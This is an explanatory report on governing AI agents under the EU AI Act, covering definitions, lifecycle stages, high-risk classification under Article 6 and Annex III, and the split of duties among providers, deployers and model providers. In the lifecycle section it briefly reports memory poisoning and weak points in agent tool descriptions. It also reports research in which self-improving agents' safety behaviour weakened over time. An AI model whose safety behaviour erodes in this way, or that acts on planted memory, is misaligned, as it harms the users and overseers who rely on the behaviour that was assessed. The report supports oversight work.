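# Governing AI Agents from Deployment to Decommissioning under the EU AI Act and Voluntary Practice

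## What is an AI agent, and what does governing it over its lifecycle mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and acting through tools such as email, databases or payment systems, with limited human involvement. A chatbot can draft a refund letter for a person to send, but an agent with access to the customer database and the payment system can also send the letter and move the money itself. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applications, write and deploy software and process invoices, so a mistake can send money to the wrong account or wrongly reject a candidate.

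Governing an agent over its lifecycle means deciding whether to launch it and on what conditions, monitoring it while it runs, controlling changes to it, and retiring it without leaving active passwords or unfinished tasks behind. The main EU law on the subject is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. As of December 2026, organisations therefore still govern their agents mostly through other laws and voluntary practice.

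### What makes a system an agent

People use the term "AI agent" loosely. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an online answer from the Act's help desk, acknowledges this and gives a minimum definition on which most people agree. Under that definition, an agent takes in input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment, for example by issuing function calls (structured requests that make other software do something). This is broad enough that a spam filter that moves messages into a folder would arguably qualify.

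*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account, which lists five functions. A customer-service agent performs all five when, for example, it handles a customer's message that a parcel arrived broken.

- **Planning.** The agent breaks the goal, resolving the complaint, into smaller tasks: find the order, check the refund policy, pay the refund.
- **Tool use.** It calls the customer database, the knowledge base and the payment service. Nannini and colleagues regard this as the critical difference from a language model on its own.
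- **Unsupervised intermediate steps.** Nobody approves the database lookups, and perhaps nobody approves the refund. This is a matter of degree, from agents that ask before every action to agents that ask before none.
- **Changing external state.** Money leaves the company's account and the order record changes.
- **Adapting to feedback.** If the payment service rejects the refund, the agent tries again, tries something else or hands the case to a person.

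### Agents and the Act's definition of an AI system

The AI Act regulates AI systems rather than agents as such. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input what outputs to produce. These outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", can affect physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues check agents against each element of this definition and find that they meet all of it. Autonomy covers the range from agents that ask permission to agents that do not. Adaptiveness covers stored memory and the adjustments an agent makes after feedback, and agents affect their environments by using tools.

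Not everyone accepted this at first. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its position because the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The difficulty seems to be the word "outputs". A person reads and acts on a prediction or recommendation, but an agent can take the action itself, such as paying a refund. According to Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act*, the Commission's early statements avoided the question of whether an action counts as an output.

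The doubt looks weak on a closer reading of the definition, because the words "such as" leave the list of outputs open and the list already includes "decisions". An agent's action also begins as an output. When an agent pays a refund, the model inside it first generates a function call, which is text in a fixed format, and ordinary software then carries it out. That text is an output that influences a virtual environment, as the definition describes. The Commission has since taken the same view. Its help desk now states, in a passage that Netskope quotes, that the Act's existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", and ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law firm's note from May 2026, treats the question as settled. Help-desk answers do not bind courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say, but a provider would be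 unwise to assume that agents fall outside the definition.

The Act's drafters deliberately did not mention agents, because they wanted a definition that would not need rewriting with each new architecture. Since July 2026 there has been one small exception. The amending regulation, whose full text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added Annex XIV, a list of codes that show which kinds of AI system an outside assessment body is competent to examine. The last code covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". The annex neither defines the phrase nor attaches any duty to it. The placement is also odd, because most agents run on general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and be built into many systems), and systems built on those models have their own code.

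### The stages of an agent's life

International standards already divide the life of an AI system into stages. ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, lists inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI, includes controls for the system lifecycle.

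The most substantial recent attempt to fit such stages to agents comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The Consensus resulted from a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government safety institutes and academics. A companion report on agents adapts the two ISO/IEC standards into three stages and assigns ten principles to them. The design and development stage covers least privilege (an agent gets only the access its current task needs), traceable identity and auditability. Testing and deployment covers validated deployment, resilience against attack and the stability of groups of agents. Operation and monitoring covers runtime assurance, the ability to interrupt the agent, legible reasoning and human oversight.

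Four stages matter most to an organisation that has built or bought an agent and must now decide what to do with it. The table matches them approximately to both schemes.

| Stage | Question for the organisation | ISO/IEC 22989 | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch decision | Is this agent, with these tools and permissions, fit for this task, and who answers for it? | Verification and validation; deployment | Testing and deployment |
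| Operation | Does the agent still act within its limits, and can someone notice and stop it if it does not? | Operation and monitoring; continuous validation | Operation and monitoring |
| Change | Is this still the agent that passed the assessment? | Re-evaluation | No separate stage |
| Retirement | What access, data and unfinished work does the agent leave behind, and who deals with them? | Retirement | No stage |

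The last column has gaps because Bengio and colleagues give change no stage of its own and leave out retirement, which they name as a subject for future work. They do address change within several of their principles, for instance when they call for fresh checks after an upgrade of the underlying model. They also warn against taking the stages too literally, because agents blur the boundaries between development, validation and deployment that older schemes assume are fairly clear. Their stages are meant to show where a control can be applied.

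Bengio and colleagues derived the ten principles by reading developers' documentation, research papers and official frameworks from several jurisdictions, and noting where independent organisations had adopted or recommended the same practice. This is good evidence of what leading developers and governments think agents need, but much weaker evidence that the practices work, since companies can agree on a control that nobody has tested well. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory. They also limit the principles to agents that malfunction or that someone has misused or compromised, and exclude agents that work exactly as built but effectively pursue the wrong goal.

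### Why approval at launch is not enough

Even thorough testing before approval covers only a sample of what an agent might do, which is one reason to keep governing it once it is running. The AI developer Anthropic, which built an automated tool for auditing models, observed in a passage cited by Bengio and colleagues that a model with broad tool access has far more possible behaviours than researchers can test by hand. Some behaviours of concern appear only over many steps in a realistic setting.

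Better testing would help with that, but not with the other problem, which is that the agent and its situation keep changing after approval.

*Tools.* An agent often depends on services that other companies host. The owner of such a service can change what it does, or the description the agent reads when deciding how to use it, without anyone changing the agent. Bengio and colleagues count tool descriptions and remotely hosted interfaces among the weak points in an agent's supply chain, and think current practice is wrong to treat tools as static.

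Many agents have a memory that persists between sessions, so an agent in its sixth month uses information that did not exist when its assessors examined it. An attacker can plant false information in that memory, but an agent's memory can also make it less safe without an attack. Bengio and colleagues report work by Shanghai AI Lab in which particular incidents in the experience of self-improving agents were enough to weaken their safety behaviour.

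The company that supplies the underlying model may fine-tune or upgrade it, which changes the part of the agent that does the planning even if the agent's own code stays the same.

*Surroundings.* The data an agent encounters, the other agents it deals with and its human supervisors all change over time. Anthropic's measurements of agents in use (also cited in the companion report) suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. A launch assessment that assumed a person would read every request may no longer describe how the agent is supervised.

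Some of these changes are deliberate, such as swapping the model or connecting a new tool, and an organisation can require a review before they happen. Other changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. Memory accumulates or a remote service starts to behave a little differently, and the result may be behavioural drift, a gradual change in the agent's behaviour from what was assessed. Because nobody submits drift for review, only monitoring can catch it. This is the practical reason for treating operation and change as separate stages, and it is why Bengio and colleagues conclude that deployment of an agent "cannot be seen as a one time approval decision".

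### The AI Act as a product-safety law

The AI Act is one of the EU's product safety laws, like those for medical devices and toys. Under these laws, the maker checks that the product meets legal requirements before selling it, keeps documents that prove this, and remains responsible for it afterwards, while public authorities police the market. This approach works best when the product in use is the same as the one the maker assessed. For the reasons just given, an agent may not stay the same for long. The Act does impose duties that continue after launch, but it centres on the assessment before launch.

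Its other organising idea is risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels. At the top are nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems come next and carry most of the duties. Below them are systems with transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The lowest level is everything else, on which the Act imposes little. General-purpose AI models have separate rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, explains that these rules depend on what a model can do. An agent can be high-risk because its provider intends it for a certain use, such as sorting CVs, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, but not simply because it is an agent.

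The Act divides responsibility by role. The *provider* is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The *model provider* is the company that supplies the general-purpose AI model that an agent runs on.

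If a retailer buys a customer-service agent from a software firm that rents its model from an AI company, the retailer is the deployer, the software firm is the provider, and the AI company is the model provider. The Act regulates the model and the system around it separately, and AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that the model provider's compliance work does not cover the agent. One company can hold several roles at once. Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments.

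For high-risk systems, Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements that the system itself must meet:

- risk management system (Article 9)
- data and data governance (Article 10)
- technical documentation (Article 11)
- record-keeping (Article 12)
- transparency and provision of information to deployers (Article 13)
- human oversight (Article 14)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

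### When the high-risk duties apply

None of these seven articles is binding yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

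The amendment took effect in time to prevent that. The signed text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, records the Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline, and it entered into force on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of twelve months.

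Legislators postponed the August 2026 date because the technical standards that show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs by more than they could justify.

Systems already in use get a further concession. Under Article 111(2) as amended, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Under the new timetable, that date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. For example, a recruitment agent put into service in March 2027 stays exempt from the high-risk duties after December 2027 unless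 its design changes significantly. If it does, the provider must comply in full, including with the assessment required of a new system.

The concession depends on when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully reached the EU market, according to Recital 39 of the amending regulation, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The provider can therefore keep selling units of the same design after the deadline without new certification. The prohibitions still apply to old systems, though, and certain large EU databases follow a separate rule. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

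How much the concession helps an agent's provider depends on what counts as a significant change in design. The recital is stricter than the article in one place, where it requires that the design "remains unchanged", but it also mentions significant changes. A provider can leave a simple credit-scoring model unchanged for years and keep the exemption. Keeping it would be much harder for a provider that regularly replaces its agent's model and connects new tools. Neither the article nor the recital settles whether replacing the model in an otherwise identical agent is a change of design.

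## When does the EU AI Act treat an agent as high-risk?

The AI Act classifies an agent by the purpose its provider intends for it, not by how strong its model is or how much money it can move. An agent that ranks job applicants for a ten-person firm is therefore high-risk, while a coding agent that could delete a software company's main database usually is not.

Article 6 sets out two routes to high-risk classification, one through regulated products (Annex I) and one through a list of sensitive uses (Annex III). The most detailed official reading of the article is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, according to *Employment Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

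The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines by early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered other AI Act documents from the Commission in late November and reported no final guidelines, though one issue of a fortnightly newsletter is weak evidence. Like the help desk's answers, the final version will not bind courts. Providers still have good reason to follow the draft, because the Commission wrote it partly for market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that will check how providers classify their systems.

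### Regulated products and safety components

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product. An agent that adjusts the dose on a hospital's infusion pumps could meet both conditions, while one that answers the hospital's email would meet neither.

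The Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the Society for Computers and Law's note *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, an AI function that only assists users or optimises performance no longer automatically brings the high-risk duties, provided its failure creates no health or safety risk. An agent that adjusts a lift's speed to save electricity would stay outside the category if its worst failure meant a higher bill, but not if a fault could injure passengers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a similar distinction in the Commission's draft, between safety functions and those for optimisation and quality control.

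For machinery, the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation. An agent that controls the emergency stop on a factory robot can therefore still count as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, but its provider will find those requirements in machinery law.

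This route does not apply to most office agents, because software that reads email and queries databases is not part of a regulated product. Whether they are high-risk depends on Annex III.

### The eight areas of Annex III

Article 6(2) covers AI systems whose provider intends them for a use on the Annex III list. The uses fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
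- employment, management of workers and access to self-employment
- essential private services, and essential public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- administration of justice and democratic processes

An agent can work in one of these areas without being high-risk. The European Commission stresses that only the specific uses on the list count, although it can amend the list through a formal procedure. In employment, for instance, the list includes recruitment, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring, but not answering a new employee's questions about company policy.

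The entry on creditworthiness covers only natural persons, so it includes an agent that scores individuals for personal loans but not one that scores companies from their balance sheets.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A provider whose system is on the Annex III list can still keep it out of the high-risk category if the system does one of four limited things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level.
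- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from those patterns, and does not replace or influence the decisions without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as showing an official the general rules on a type of benefit.

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions, and the provider does not have to show separately that it is harmless. But the European Commission interprets all four narrowly because they exempt systems from rules that protect fundamental rights. It also interprets them in light of a general requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Software that files visa documents under "travel itinerary" or "identity documents" can qualify. It cannot qualify if it also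 marks documents as useful or less useful, because the label influences the official who reads the file. Similarly, giving general information about the law can count as preparation, but making a recommendation on a particular person's case cannot.

None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve any prediction or judgement. Denying the exceptions to systems that profile makes sense because the exceptions are meant for systems that leave the judging of people to someone else.

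A system that profiles people cannot use the exception, even if those people are not the ones the Annex III entry mainly protects. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. It could qualify as detecting patterns in past decisions, but it loses the exception because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. Before launch, they must explain their reasons in a written assessment, including why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the assessment at any time, order corrections if they disagree with it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

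### How the Commission reads intended purpose

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. If a provider's technical file describes an agent as a note-taking assistant but its advertisements present it as a recruiter, the advertisements also count as evidence of its intended purpose.

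In the draft, the European Commission applies this to systems with many uses. If the materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its purpose, particularly where the system is capable of them and the provider could reasonably foresee them.

A ban on high-risk use in the terms of service does not keep an agent out of the high-risk category if the provider's examples or product positioning promote such use. The ban is only one part of the provider's description of the agent, and the rest contradicts it. To exclude hiring uses effectively, the provider has to rule them out clearly and concretely in all of its materials.

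The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market or into service, so an agent can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

### Human involvement and teams of agents

Many companies require a person, such as a manager, to approve what an agent proposes. The European Commission's position is that this does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because human approval does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is high-risk. The person's role can affect classification only when a provider relies on an Article 6(3) exception, as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or comes after a person has finished the work. If an agent evaluates people, adding an approval step does not make that evaluation preparatory.

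Under the draft, the Commission assesses a system made up of several agents as a whole. If the agents' combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual in an Annex III use, the combination is a single high-risk system, and exemptions for individual parts no longer apply. The draft explicitly extends this to agentic AI systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. For example, a developer could not avoid this assessment by building one agent to read applications, another to score them and a third to contact applicants, and then arguing that at least two of the three do only clerical work.

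A part can still stay outside the high-risk category if it is separable and feeds nothing into the decision. It is unclear how far this helps agents, because the draft is inconsistent. A later paragraph could be read as denying the exceptions to any system that is part of an interconnected agentic system, whatever the system as a whole does. On that reading, a tool that converts CVs into a standard format would lose its exemption once an agent called it, even if the agent evaluated nobody. The Commission probably did not intend this, since the test in the earlier passage is whether the parts together serve a high-risk purpose. Until the final text resolves the point, a provider that relies on the earlier passage takes some risk.

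### Classifying a recruitment agent

Suppose a software firm sells a recruitment agent to employers. The agent screens CVs against a job's requirements, ranks the remaining candidates, books interviews with the highest-ranked and drafts rejection emails to the others. A recruiter approves the shortlist and sends the emails.

The agent is an AI system, as most agents are, and it is not part of a regulated product, so the firm can go directly to Annex III. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The firm sells the agent for that purpose, so the agent falls under Annex III.

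The firm might next look for an exception. The table shows whether each function would qualify for one if the firm sold it separately, based mostly on examples from the European Commission.

| Function | Class if sold separately | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screening CVs | High-risk | It affects who reaches the next stage. Only descriptive work, such as converting files or sorting degrees into standard categories, would be exempt. |
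| Ranking candidates | High-risk | A ranking evaluates people and influences the recruiter's choice. |
| Booking interviews | Exempt | The task is purely logistical. |
| Drafting rejections | Probably exempt if a recruiter has already made the decision | The Commission exempts emails that acknowledge an application and tools that polish a manager's finished evaluation. Its recruitment examples do not include rejections. |

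In the actual product, the four functions work together. The ranking determines who gets an interview and who gets a rejection, so the agent as a whole influences individual hiring decisions. The booking and email functions are therefore part of one high-risk system. A booking tool sold separately could remain exempt if it takes a list of names from a recruiter, but a tool that picks the names from the ranking takes part in the selection.

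An agent that ranks candidates by their likely performance is also profiling them, because it uses personal data to evaluate them, and profiling rules out every exception. The recruiter's approval does not change the classification. In the draft, the Commission classifies a very similar ranking tool as high-risk, even though users can review and override its recommendations, because its scores are a primary input to the decision.

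The recruitment agent is therefore high-risk as a whole. An agent that works for the jobseeker can be outside the category even if it analyses similar data. The Commission's examples include tools that adapt a jobseeker's CV to a vacancy and tools that rank vacancies for them. Both are outside point 4(a) because the jobseeker controls them and the employer never sees their recommendations.

### A refund agent and a coding agent

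A retailer's agent that reads complaints, checks orders and refunds customers is not high-risk, because Annex III does not list that use. The closest part is point 5, on essential services, but the European Commission lists only four uses there: public benefits and services, the creditworthiness of individuals, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. The agent would not be high-risk even if it paid out thousands of euros a day without human approval, though other laws still apply to it. The provider does not need an exception from the high-risk rules, so it does not have to register one.

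Profiling does not make the refund agent high-risk either. If the agent estimates which customers are likely to make dishonest claims, it may well be profiling them, but under Article 6(3) profiling only removes an exception for systems already listed in Annex III.

Small changes to the agent's job could put it on the list:

- If it also decides whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it comes under the entry on creditworthiness.
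- If it answers the telephone and infers from callers' voices how angry they are, it is likely to count as emotion recognition, which is in the biometrics area. The Commission treats voice as a source of biometric data. Inferring anger from a typed message does not use biometric data and would not have this effect.
- If a public authority uses it to reclaim benefits from people, it comes under the entry on public assistance.

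A coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software is not on the list either, for the same reason. It would most likely become high-risk by monitoring or evaluating workers' performance, which point 4(b) covers. Under the draft, a system that points out possible mistakes only to the workers it helps is not high-risk, provided its designers did not intend it to push those workers to produce more. If the coding agent also scores each programmer's work and sends the scores to a manager, it evaluates workers and comes under point 4(b).

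### What has become clearer since 2023

Companies found classification difficult before the Act was final. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, examined 106 AI use cases and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. The Act was still under negotiation, so that figure is not a good estimate of how many systems would be unclear today.

It is now clearer which systems with one fixed purpose are high-risk, because the final Act contains the four exceptions and the European Commission gives worked examples of both exempt and high-risk systems. A system that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications. It is high-risk if it works out the necessary qualifications itself, or if it also judges CVs against the description it wrote. Someone who knows what a hiring tool does can now classify it with reasonable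 confidence in most cases.

The main remaining doubt about such tools is how large their effect must be. The Commission writes in its draft that tools which predict candidates' success or help to write job descriptions "may or may not" fall under the employment entries, depending on whether they substantively affect people's career prospects, but it sets no threshold. Agents with no fixed purpose raise a more basic problem, because it is unclear what they are for.

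### A general-purpose agent that a customer uses for hiring

Suppose a company sells an office agent that can read files, browse the web and send email. An HR manager at one of its customers gives the agent a folder of 300 CVs and asks for the ten best candidates. The office agent is now doing the same work as the recruitment agent. Whether the company sold a high-risk system depends on whose description determines the system's intended purpose, and interpretations differ.

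On the narrow reading, only the uses the provider has specified count. This stays close to Article 3(12), which refers to the use "intended by the provider". The HR manager's instruction comes from the customer, so it cannot change what the provider intended. Parts of the European Commission's draft support this reading. The Commission writes that a system whose intended purpose does not include an Annex III use cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2). In a footnote, it adds that software for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed bidder, as long as it does not in effect select the person.

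Article 25 also supports the narrow reading. It covers people who change the purpose of a general-purpose AI system that was not high-risk, so its drafters must have assumed that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk.

Under the broad reading, which the draft applies to systems with many uses, the provider's whole presentation matters, and failing to exclude high-risk uses counts against the provider. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, thinks this effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider takes clear and coherent steps to exclude them. The firm warns that this "may set a high bar", since many providers name recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

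Foreseeability complicates the broad reading. The European Commission notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, yet it also uses foreseeability to decide what that purpose includes. The two positions are compatible if misuse means going against a limit the provider has set. A provider that advertises an agent for any office task has set no limit, so an HR manager who uses it on CVs is not misusing it.

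Neither the Act nor the draft supports classifying the system a provider sold by its actual use, though a customer might argue for that reading. Actual use can still affect the customer's own duties. The other readings differ on only one of the three cases in the table.

| What the provider's materials contain | Narrow reading | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements that offer hiring as a use, with a ban on it in the terms of service | High-risk, because advertisements are part of the description | High-risk |
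| "Any office task", with no exclusions | Arguably not high-risk | High-risk, particularly if hiring is feasible and foreseeable |
| A clear exclusion of hiring in all materials | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

In the disputed case, the Act's purpose supports the Commission's reading, because the narrow reading would let a provider avoid the high-risk duties by describing its product vaguely. But the narrow reading fits the wording of the definition better, since a provider that never mentions hiring has not obviously "specified" it as a use. A court could reasonably adopt either reading.

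Many providers will probably avoid the dispute by excluding hiring and other Annex III uses everywhere. In its passage on exclusions, the Commission asks for clear and consistent descriptions but does not mention a technical block, so the agent might still rank the 300 CVs when the HR manager asks. The customer would then be using the agent for a purpose its provider had excluded, and could itself become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

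## Who carries the legal duties, and who enforces them?

The provider of a high-risk agent has most of the legal duties. The deployer has fewer, and the model provider's duties cover the model but not the agent built on it. This division works well when one company makes the whole product. But agents usually combine parts from several companies, so the company legally responsible for an agent may not know how all of its parts behave.

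National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the duties for high-risk systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models and most agents that come from the same company as their model.

### The duties of each role

Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. The provider must also run a quality management system, keep the documentation and any logs it controls, carry out the conformity assessment before launch, register most Annex III systems in an EU database, and correct the system if it does not comply.

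Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose, and it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them, and a deployer whose Annex III system helps make decisions about people must tell those people.

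Article 53 requires the model provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, and their failures could spread widely across the EU market. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and reduce those risks, among other additional duties.

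Articles 53 and 55 already apply, but Articles 16, 25 and 26 follow the delayed timetable for high-risk systems.

### What each company can see and control

The software firm that sells the recruitment agent rents a model, writes the agent's instructions, and connects a calendar service and a web search tool. If the agent ranks people with career breaks too low, the cause could be a bias in the model, a sentence in the firm's instructions, a web page that the search tool returned, or the job requirements that the employer entered.

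| Company | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training, built-in safeguards and updates | How the model behaves with this agent's instructions and tools |
| Software firm (provider) | The instructions, the choice of tools and the tests before launch | How the model was trained, or when the owner of a remote tool changes it |
| Employer (deployer) | The job requirements, the people who oversee the agent and the use of its rankings | Why the agent preferred one candidate to another |
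| Owner of the search tool | The results the tool returns | That a high-risk system is using the tool |

Some firms reach a model through another company's cloud service and so may have no contract with the company that made the model, as Schnurr (2026) describes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE. An agent may also consist of several smaller agents, each with its own model. Their interaction can produce behaviour that none of the models shows alone, so information about each model would not be enough to assess the whole agent.

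The Act relies on contracts to close these gaps. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or other component for that system must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that make tools public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models.

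The software firm can probably get such an agreement from the calendar company. Web search is harder because, as Schnurr points out, the agent connects to outside services only while it is running. A service's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Many of these services are free to use but lack an open-source licence, so the exemption does not cover them. Schnurr leaves open whether they should be exempt. For now, the firm's safest course is to limit the agent to tools whose owners have signed an agreement, even if that makes it less useful.

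Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk systems if the duty to share information looks uncertain or excessive, which would hurt valuable uses such as medical treatment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the series or gave input, and such companies have an interest in light duties for suppliers. The concern is still reasonable, because a search company gains little from one recruitment agent and could block it.

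### Three ways a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A staffing agency that sells the recruitment agent under its own brand would be an example, although the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract.
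2. It makes a substantial modification (broadly, a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose) to a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

The third way matters most for agents, because a customer can give a general-purpose agent a new job by writing a page of instructions, without changing any code. Schnurr thinks using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would probably count as changing its purpose. The Act does not specify how much the customer has to do to change the purpose. A permanent hiring set-up with its own instructions and access to the applicant database looks like a clear case. It is much less clear whether a manager's single request to rank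 some CVs is enough.

### What the original provider must hand over

Once a customer becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new one comply. The Act already contained a general duty to cooperate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending regulation, added three things to Article 25(2) that the original provider must supply where relevant:

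- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16
- information about the system's known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly stated that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Turning an office agent into a recruitment agent

If a company buys a general-purpose office agent and sets it up to screen and rank applicants for its own jobs, who carries the legal duties depends largely on what the vendor wrote about the product. The table assumes that the company keeps the vendor's brand.

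| Vendor's materials | Provider of the recruitment agent | What the vendor owes |
|---|---|---|
| "Any office task", with no exclusions | The vendor, on the Commission's draft reading of intended purpose; the company, on the narrow reading | All the provider's duties on the first reading; the help in Article 25(2) on the second |
| A specific harmless purpose, such as taking notes in meetings, with nothing about high-risk use | The company | The help in Article 25(2) |
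| A clear statement in all materials that customers must not use the agent for hiring or turn it into a high-risk system | The company | Nothing under Article 25(2) |

In the first row, the vendor is the provider under the Commission's reading because the agent was already high-risk when the company bought it. The third way of becoming a provider applies only to systems that were not already high-risk.

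A vendor therefore has two reasons to rule out high-risk uses. Doing so keeps its product out of the high-risk category and frees the vendor from having to help a customer that ignores the exclusion. If most vendors do this, the more detailed duty to hand over information will rarely apply to general-purpose agents.

In the last row, the company has all the duties of Article 16 but no right under Article 25(2) to the vendor's documentation. It would have to write technical documentation for an agent whose design it has not seen, and test the rankings for bias from the outside. It could try to contract for the vendor's help, but it would usually do better to choose a product whose vendor accepts the role of provider for hiring uses.

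The company might also argue that Article 25(4) requires the vendor to make a written agreement with it. That provision covers anyone who supplies an AI system for use in a high-risk system, and it has no exception for suppliers that forbid such use. The vendor could reply that this reading would make the exception in Article 25(2) pointless. The text does not settle which is right.

### What the Code of Practice asks of model providers

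The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how model providers can meet their duties under the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. The paper says the Code gives signatories a presumption of conformity with the Act, but Recital 41 of the amending regulation contradicts this. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

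The chapter on safety and security is the most relevant to agents, but it applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks that arise from the model's capabilities.

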